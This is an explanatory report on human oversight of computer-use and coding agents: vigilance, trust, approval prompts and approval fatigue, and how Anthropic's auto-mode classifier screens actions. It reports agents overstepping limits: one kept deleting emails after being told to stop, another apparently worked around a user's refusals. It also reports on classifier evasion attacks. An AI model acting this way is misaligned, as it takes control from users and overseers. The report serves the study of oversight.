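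### Why detection falls

The second and third overseers in the table miss the same number of harmful actions for different reasons. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell signals from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence she needs before she responds. A common measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the fresh overseer, d′ is 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. For the second overseer, it is 0.25 − (−2.65), still about 2.9, so she can recognise harm as well as before but now uses a stricter criterion. For the third, d′ has dropped to 2.3.

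Researchers have argued since 1963 about what causes the vigilance decrement. That year, one pair of experimenters attributed it to a stricter criterion, and another pair found a loss of sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many studies support the stricter criterion, and that real losses of sensitivity occur mostly in demanding tasks where signals are hard to make out or events come quickly.

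A loss of sensitivity is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion when false alarms are rare. If someone already makes almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can lower only her hits, which the formula counts as lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2016 by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. Some lists also included other animals, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the animal words, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the shift in criterion remained. Critics have disputed the study's methods and its treatment of earlier research.

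People may also glance away or daydream. During these lapses they make neither hits nor false alarms, which can look like a change in either sensitivity or the criterion. A 2021 analysis that allowed for all three causes found evidence of each. When other researchers applied the same method to a large set of existing data, they found evidence of lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

A stricter criterion may be a reasonable response to experience. People often start a watch expecting more signals than they get, and they respond less as they learn the true rate. One researcher reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. An overseer who let a doubtful click pass after seeing hundreds of harmless ones would be making a similar adjustment.

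The Dalhousie review concludes that no single explanation covers every case, which matters for choosing a remedy. A clearer display might help someone who can't recognise an error, but it would do nothing for someone whose mind has wandered.

### Complacency when there is other work to do

Automation complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance.

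Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target on track and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high for some people, stayed lower for others, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest.

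After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. The constant group included both consistently good and consistently poor routines, so the result suggests that people relaxed when the automation was predictable, not only when it was excellent.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, but the simulator's malfunctions may have been easier to see than a slightly longer jump of a clock hand. Another possible reason is that complacency is mainly a decision about where to look, so it appears only when something else competes for attention.

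People usually delegate a task to an agent because they have something else to do. Parasuraman and colleagues' multitasking condition is therefore a better model of agent oversight than the clock task. Their results also suggest that an agent with a steady record is particularly easy to neglect.

### Losing track of the situation

An overseer may notice that something is wrong without knowing what to do about it. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Someone watching the museum booking may perceive that the basket contains two tickets, but not understand that they are non-refundable or anticipate that the next click will pay for them.

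People tend to lose situation awareness when they stop doing a task themselves. In one experiment on automated navigation, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the automation failed. The most likely cause was the change from actively working out a route to passively reviewing one. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) adds that people who are out of the loop can lose the manual skills needed to recover from a failure.

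*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why taking over from automation is so hard. The operator of an industrial plant needs time to build up a mental set of predictions and decisions about the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring may have to act at once with little of that knowledge, usually when the process is behaving strangely.

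Automation can also hide a problem until it is hard to fix. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilots didn't notice the failure. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the pilots recovered it. A computer-use agent might similarly respond to a declined payment by trying another saved card, and the buyer would learn of the decline only after the agent had used the second card. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor themselves for unusual corrections.

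She also doubted that people could do the monitoring. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, so alarms would have to do the job. This is too sweeping, because in some experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources, people showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. But she also asked who would notice when the alarm wasn't working, and that question still applies to agents that have software monitors. She pointed out that requiring the operator to keep a log wouldn't ensure that anyone noticed, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

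Keeping the person involved in some of the decisions may be a better answer. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students play a game in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The researchers compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, in four ten-minute trials. In two trials the computer handed control back three times, for a minute each time. In the other two the screen froze while the students answered questions about the state of the game.

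Students got the most done when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They got less done when they worked entirely by hand or when the computer helped with strategy. By analogy, the museum buyer would choose between the 11:45 slot and another day, and the agent would do the clicking. But the result is about how much people got done in a short game, not how well they would recover after hours of watching.

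According to NASA slides summarising the research, more highly automated systems bring greater benefits when they work and greater problems when they fail, although transparency can reduce those problems.

### Matching trust to what the agent can do

John Lee and Katrina See set out an influential account of trust in automation in 2004. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as leaving a weak agent alone with a credit card, and too little leads to disuse, such as never giving a capable agent any work.

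They also distinguished two ways trust can be too coarse. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. If a new model makes half as many errors but the buyer's trust doesn't change, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. If her trust is specific, she might trust the agent to find a date but not to notice pre-ticked boxes, and trust it less in the week after the museum redesigns its website.

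People can base trust on what a system has done, how it works, or what its makers designed it to do. Watching an agent for hours mostly provides evidence of what it has done, and that evidence accumulates slowly when failures are rare. A buyer who knows how an agent works may know where to look before anything has gone wrong.

The timing of a failure also affects trust. In 2013, Desai and colleagues had people supervise a robot driving through an obstacle course and asked them during the run whether their trust had changed. Early drops in reliability reduced trust, but a questionnaire at the end masked the loss. Trust was slow to change once it had formed. When the robot displayed how confident it was, people changed how they divided control with it, independently of any change in trust.

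People may also abandon a system that performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. They later found that people would use an imperfect model more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so aversion isn't a general attitude to machines. It seems to depend on having seen the errors and having no way to correct them. Editing a plan or unticking a donation box gives an agent's user that kind of control.

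But *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) found, in two experiments with more than 500 people each, that explanations and control settings could lead people to trust recommendation systems too much. Poorer recommendations reduced this by making people use their own judgement. Rodriguez suggests that a less reliable agent can sometimes help people calibrate their trust. Bainbridge had considered raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, but called this a mistake because they would stop trusting the computer. For an agent that handles money, her objection is stronger than Rodriguez's suggestion, because it would make little sense to introduce real payment errors to teach the buyer to look for them.

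### "Looks Fine to Me"

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice an agent's errors when nothing on the screen flags them. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without checking it carefully.

Many of these people adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and how well the AI had done before. One said they examine its work at first and stop "once I know it is doing a good job". Some checked less on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had been checking less. One said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

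The researchers then ran a laboratory study with 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each person did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and a visible defect in the third. The order varied between people.

Participants had to run automated checks before submitting each solution. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, while code with a visible defect failed, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

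People readily identified the visible defects. They fixed only 39% of the silent ones (28 of the 71 with usable results). Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, depending on the defect, so a different set of tasks would give a different overall rate.

People's confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

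The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. This fits Mackworth's finding that feedback helps, though participants also had more practice by then. Their average confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an agent could regain a user's trust with one correct task and then make a mistake that the user doesn't check for.

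Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, compared with five in 1,000 in the earlier example, so people had good reason to be suspicious. They still missed most of the silent defects. But some said they had made less effort because the tasks didn't matter. The study also used short tasks and planted errors, so it can't show what happens over a long day with a real project.

### Activity without useful checking

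Most participants did more than the study required. The researchers traced what happened in all 71 tasks with silent defects:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required ones | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
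| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without a targeted test, one through a general check and one by reading the code.

The biggest drop was between making any check and making a relevant one. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person had to consider how this particular code might be wrong.

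Many people asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. This can help if the user understands what the tests cover, but otherwise she has handed over the checking along with the programming. In five tasks, people had the revealing output in front of them and didn't realise what it meant.

The museum buyer could make the same mistake. She might scroll through the confirmation, see the museum's logo and the total, and ask the agent whether everything is correct. This would feel like checking, but she would notice a ticket for the wrong Saturday only by comparing its date with her calendar.

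### Measuring reliance from behaviour

Because confidence and activity can both mislead, Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight was how confident and thorough people said they had been. Behavioural oversight was what they did to evaluate the code, and effective oversight was whether they fixed the defect planted in it.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative than their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when people caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But a high rating was useful mainly when it was above that person's usual rating, and meant little when comparing one person with another.

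Time spent was a better indicator of whether people would fix the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also went without typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed. Software that treated a lack of typing as inattention would therefore have flagged some of the people who were reviewing carefully.

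The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, gaze settled on new points more often in the task where they succeeded. Pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use, and heart and breathing measures from a watch didn't distinguish successes from failures. The study gives little support to products that claim to detect poor oversight from a user's eyes or pulse.

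Trust ratings can't replace measures of behaviour either. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people judged AI answers to seven questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do on a similar task: reject the AI's help, use it and check the output, or delegate fully.

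People delegated more when they rated their trust higher, but even at the highest trust rating they chose to check in 37 of 64 cases. They also rejected help in 26 cases where they had rated their trust at 3. They became more willing to delegate as the session went on, and their trust ratings did not fully explain the change. The odds of a choice that gave the AI more control rose by about 22% with each task. This could reflect familiarity or fatigue. In the earlier of two groups, everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so the videos themselves may explain some of the change.

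These were intentions about a future task, which people could state without having to act on them. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people hand over, what they inspect afterwards and when they take control back, but have not yet tested the method.

To test an agent's interface, evaluators could plant known errors in some runs and leave others correct, then count how often people reject or correct the flawed work and how often they accept the correct work. Both rates are necessary because someone who rejects everything will catch every error but also reject all the correct work.

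### Whether a slow agent is harder to monitor

None of these experiments varied an agent's speed, so they can't show directly whether slowness makes people less attentive or less trusting. The vigilance research offers some indirect evidence, but it is mixed.

People detect signals faster and more accurately when the events they are watching come slowly, and their performance declines less over time. A slow agent also leaves each screen up for longer. In laboratory tasks, people detected signals better the longer the signals stayed visible, up to about four seconds, so a wrong date that stays on the screen for 15 seconds should be easier to catch than one that appears only briefly.

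But those experiments compared fast and slow events over a fixed period, whereas a slow agent takes longer to do the same work. At 30 seconds per step instead of 15, the run of 1,000 actions would take more than eight hours, and the harmful actions would be about 100 minutes apart. The steps would also come at irregular intervals, which makes monitoring harder because people who rest between events may miss one.

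A direct experiment could show people the same run at two speeds, with the same planted errors, and let them do other work as real users would. It would need to record both how many errors they caught and how long they spent watching, because people might catch more errors in a slower run simply by watching for longer.

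## Asking for approval before an action

An approval prompt protects the museum buyer only if the software stops before the right actions and she reads the prompt before clicking "Allow". Most of the data on whether people read these prompts come from programming agents, which can show dozens of them a day.

### From trigger to answer

Software can pause the agent before every action, before certain types of action, or whenever a model classifies an action as risky. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also advises developers to set an explicit policy for payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to other people. For the museum booking, that might mean one prompt before paying and another if the agent is about to open an account in the buyer's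 name.

Some products let the agent decide when to ask for approval. In Microsoft's computer-use product, the agent contacts a person named in its settings when it needs confirmation or more information. This works only if the agent recognises that it needs help, and a written instruction to ask first may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Separate software that held each deletion until she responded would not have depended on the agent following her instructions.

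That software needs information about what an action does. Yan built a program in which a language model sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and then applies the user's rules. In a simulation where the user had banned one type of action, the program wrongly allowed 14% of the banned tools and wrongly blocked 4% of the permitted ones.

The prompt may contain very little information. Osaurus' *Computer Use*, the documentation for a small agent product, describes a confirmation card that shows the app, the action, what the agent will click and any text it will type. The museum buyer might read that the agent will click "Continue" in her browser and not realise that this button pays for the tickets. The cards appear in the chat window, so she also has to keep it open.

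Osaurus lets the user allow or deny the action. Many programming agents also let her allow similar actions for the rest of the session or permanently. This saves time, but it can remove far more prompts than she intended. Claude Code is a programming agent that works largely by running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

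### After a refusal

When a user refuses an action, the agent can stop, ask what the user would prefer, or look for another way to finish the task. Users often want the agent to find another way. For example, if a user won't let the agent open an account to buy something, it can check out as a guest.

An agent that is refused permission may also find another route that defeats the purpose of the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a practitioner who refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting them.

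Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If the museum buyer clicks "Deny", she might mean "Don't use this card" or "Don't buy anything yet", and the button can't distinguish the two. If she rules out buying anything, the software should also block a purchase with store credit or through another website, even if the agent makes a new plan.

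### How practitioners handle prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose several answers.

| What practitioners said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
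| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Almost all of them (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of permission. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never let it see email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. The limit on email would be hard to keep with a computer-use agent, because if the buyer lets it open her inbox to find the museum's confirmation, it will see other messages on the same screen.

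Interviewees said they paid less attention mainly because the prompts became familiar and reading them took time that the agent was supposed to save. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so it probably overstates how careful people are. But it suggests that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because someone who clicks "Allow" 40 times before a deadline may just want to finish.

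### What a high approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Approval rates could also be high because the agent mostly asks to do harmless things.

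Suppose two users each see 1,000 approval requests, 10 of them dangerous, and each refuses 30. The first user reads every request and refuses all 10 dangerous ones, along with 20 harmless ones she has no use for. The second refuses 30 at random, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous requests. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so you can't tell from the rate which user was careful.

A better measure separates the requests that people should approve from those they should question. Yan did this in an experiment where 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions in a simulated day. They approved about 73% of the actions, but 94% of those the task required and only 40% of those that went beyond it. Nearly everyone let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

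*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, the prompts didn't make the effect of the action clear. Because the collection contains only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

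### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

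The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If either the testers or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. Routine human approval would therefore have been a poor backup for the check in this experiment.

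Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check was equally effective throughout. The drop in testers' refusals resembles the vigilance decrement and fits what practitioners said about familiar prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start.

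The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be with their own files. They had none of their own work to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People may also have seen refusing as a delay in a job they were being paid to do.

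With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% average is precise to within about two percentage points for this setting. But each person saw one planted command, so the experiment can't measure whether an individual is usually careful or how many harmless requests people would refuse. We can also infer little from it about how the museum buyer would respond to a plain question about $54 of her own money. The experiment is strong evidence that people can miss an obvious danger among routine technical prompts, but the 13.6% isn't a general rate for human approval.

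Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks. Anthropic also sells the product, so an independent test would be valuable.

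### How automated screening works

Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without further review, since the user can usually inspect and undo such edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reconsiders the same information with more reasoning. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, so false alarms delayed the agent much less.

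The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out pages and files makes it harder for an attacker to influence the classifier with hidden instructions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

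In the earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an agent asked to "Sort out Saturday" can't tell from that request whether the museum buyer will accept non-refundable tickets.

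The August report gives newer results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the check, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9% of such attacks even without auto mode, so the result shows little about what the screening adds.

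These methods may be harder to apply to a computer-use agent. The effect of a text command is often clear from its text, but a click may be recorded only as a position on the screen. The classifier would need the button's label and probably some of the surrounding page to detect that a click makes a payment. An attacker could control that text, so including it would weaken one of the protections.

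Automated screening has nevertheless become common. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan in later versions.

### Whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Salerno and colleagues say that many commercial products offer a choice between tiresome manual approval and automated decisions that users can't easily inspect.

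Yan compared three ways of overseeing an agent in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assigned task required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest to the person. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

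| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Screening by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model sent all seven overreach actions to the person for approval, along with three that the task required. Although most of the prompts this group saw were about overreach, people approved 46% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw 18 prompts, so fewer prompts didn't make them more likely to refuse. But participants finished the whole study in only about 11 minutes, which left little time to develop the fatigue that practitioners describe after months of use. Rare prompts might help more over a longer period.

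People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach. Yan can't explain why this rate was so high. The prompts covered only categories that people hadn't already allowed or banned, which complicates the comparison. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, but the group was already less protected in the original random sample.

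Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. A traveller might be glad to be offered insurance she hadn't asked for, and nobody in the study was spending their own money. The clearest missed opportunity involved private information. The agent never needed to read it, so a "never" rule would not have hindered the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one.

Yan recommends showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, how many prompts it is likely to cause. Software could also suggest a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new recipients. The user should have to confirm the new rule, since her earlier approvals may have been hasty.

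### Reviewing the plan first

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. It takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely.

That is plausible, because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. But a plan also gives the user more to disagree with. A buyer might reject one without finding a mistake, because she remembers that she prefers Sunday. Rejecting a plan before work starts also causes little disruption, whereas refusing a command can hold up a nearly finished task. The two rejection rates therefore don't measure attention alone.

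In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to use four oversight strategies with computer-use agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies based on plans, but these strategies didn't help people as much in correcting problematic actions once they were visible.

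A plan can prevent a mistake by letting the user settle a question early. If the plan includes "Choose a Saturday slot after noon", the buyer can add "and ask me if none is free", which makes the agent less likely to book 11:45. But the plan probably won't include a donation box that the agent finds at checkout. Approving the plan doesn't help her notice the box, and might even make her feel that she has already done her checking.

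Interviews in the study suggest that people who had a control used it only when they recognised that a risky moment required their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences between situations were in how much people trusted the agent.

Plan review also depends on the quality of the plan. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of everyday tasks such as booking flights, in which agents were useful when they had a good plan and the user stayed involved. Plans that only looked plausible damaged trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that experienced developers sometimes assume an agent will do exactly what its plan says. The museum buyer can avoid this risk by approving the plan at the start and still requiring the agent to ask again before paying.

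### Making a risky moment recognisable

An approval prompt should describe the effect of an action, because the action itself may look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run setup.py, a common step when installing software. Approving it lets any code in the file run.

An accurate description of one action can still be too narrow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes four kinds of prompt for when several permitted actions add up to something the user has forbidden. Suppose the museum buyer has told the agent not to share her family's personal details. The agent opens a scan of her son's passport to check his age for a child ticket, then fills in a membership form and is about to click "Save". The wording in the table is invented.

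| Kind of prompt | What the buyer might see |
|---|---|
| Conventional | "Allow the agent to click Save?" |
| With action details | "Save the membership form with date of birth 14 May 2017?" |
| With a log in time order | The same details, her rule about family information, and a list of everything the agent has done |
| With linked consequences | "This will send your son's date of birth, copied from his passport, to the museum. You asked the agent not to share family details." |

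The last two prompts contain the same facts, but with the log, the buyer has to find the passport scan among dozens of steps and work out why it matters. The linked version shows her the connection, though it could mislead her if the software linked the wrong steps.

Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study also cared about whether they could undo an action and whether it fitted the task. A useful prompt for the museum payment would be "Pay $54 for two tickets, Saturday 11:45? You asked for the afternoon. No refunds." The buttons could be labelled "Pay", "Don't pay" and "See other times".

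The mismatch with the buyer's request should be the most prominent part of the prompt, because it distinguishes this prompt from every other payment prompt and is the part she can judge best. If the same red warning appeared on every payment, she would soon be as used to it as she is to the "Allow" button.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the agent's answer. For an important booking, the buyer could enter the date again without seeing the one in the basket, and the software could compare the two dates. This would catch a wrong date even if the buyer was barely paying attention to the prompt. It would be irritating for small purchases, and the researchers acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

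Clear wording alone doesn't stop people from approving actions they should reject. The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and people still approved much of the overreach. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

### Which decisions to leave to people

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people still have to oversee agents because no test before release can cover every situation an agent will meet. They also argue that oversight wears down the attention and skill it requires. If companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept. They propose giving overseers better support, including breaks, training and prompts designed to make them think.

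This is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether the full set of remedies works. In Anthropic's experiment, software caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did, but the testers were answering a stream of routine prompts, the arrangement that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well someone would judge one important decision a week, with time to think and a clear account of the consequences.

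The strongest reason to ask a person is that she knows what she wants. Software can detect non-refundable payments without getting tired, but only the buyer knows whether she would accept an earlier slot. Anthropic's classifier had most trouble with this kind of question, recognising a danger but misjudging whether the user had agreed to it. It makes sense to let software handle routine actions, block those that almost nobody would want, and ask the person when an action is consequential and her wishes are unclear. Auto mode already has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending private code or passwords to outsiders.

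Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues add that the approver shouldn't benefit from saying yes. An employee with a sales target, for example, shouldn't be the only person checking an agent's discount offers.

Companies can test whether approval still works by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, much as Anthropic did. They can also check whether people are approving requests faster even as the requests get more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. People might also learn to recognise the planted requests without getting better at spotting real ones.

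For the most serious actions, the person can do the final step herself. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed went further and said they would rather delete files or change system settings by hand. The museum buyer could let the agent fill the basket and then press "Pay" herself. She might still overlook the wrong date, but clicking "Allow" out of habit would no longer let the agent spend her money.

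## Choosing when to ask the person to check

An approval prompt protects against one risky action, such as a payment, but does little about an ordinary mistake early in a run. If the agent opens the wrong month in the museum's calendar, everything it does afterwards may be wasted, and the buyer may not find out until the last page. She could catch the mistake sooner at a checkpoint, but every checkpoint takes some of her time, so choosing when to ask means weighing that time against the work that could be wasted if the agent continues.

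### When a question is worth the interruption

In 1999, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a rule for this comparison. His program LookOut read the email that a user had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected utility:

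expected utility = p × (value if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if she doesn't)

An agent could apply the same rule to the museum booking. Suppose no afternoon slot is left, and p is the probability that the buyer would accept 11:45. This table uses invented values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent does | Value if she would accept 11:45 | Value if she wouldn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
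| Books the slot | 1.0 | 0.0 | p |
| Asks her | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1p |
| Leaves the slot | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8p |

Asking and leaving the slot are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.22. Asking and booking are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.89. The agent should therefore ask if it estimates that p is between 0.22 and 0.89.

The range depends on the stakes. If the ticket is refundable, an unwanted booking might be worth 0.6 instead of 0, and the agent could book without asking above 67%. The range also depends on what the buyer is doing. If she is in a meeting, a question might be worth 0.2 less whatever her answer, so the agent should ask only between 44% and 67%.

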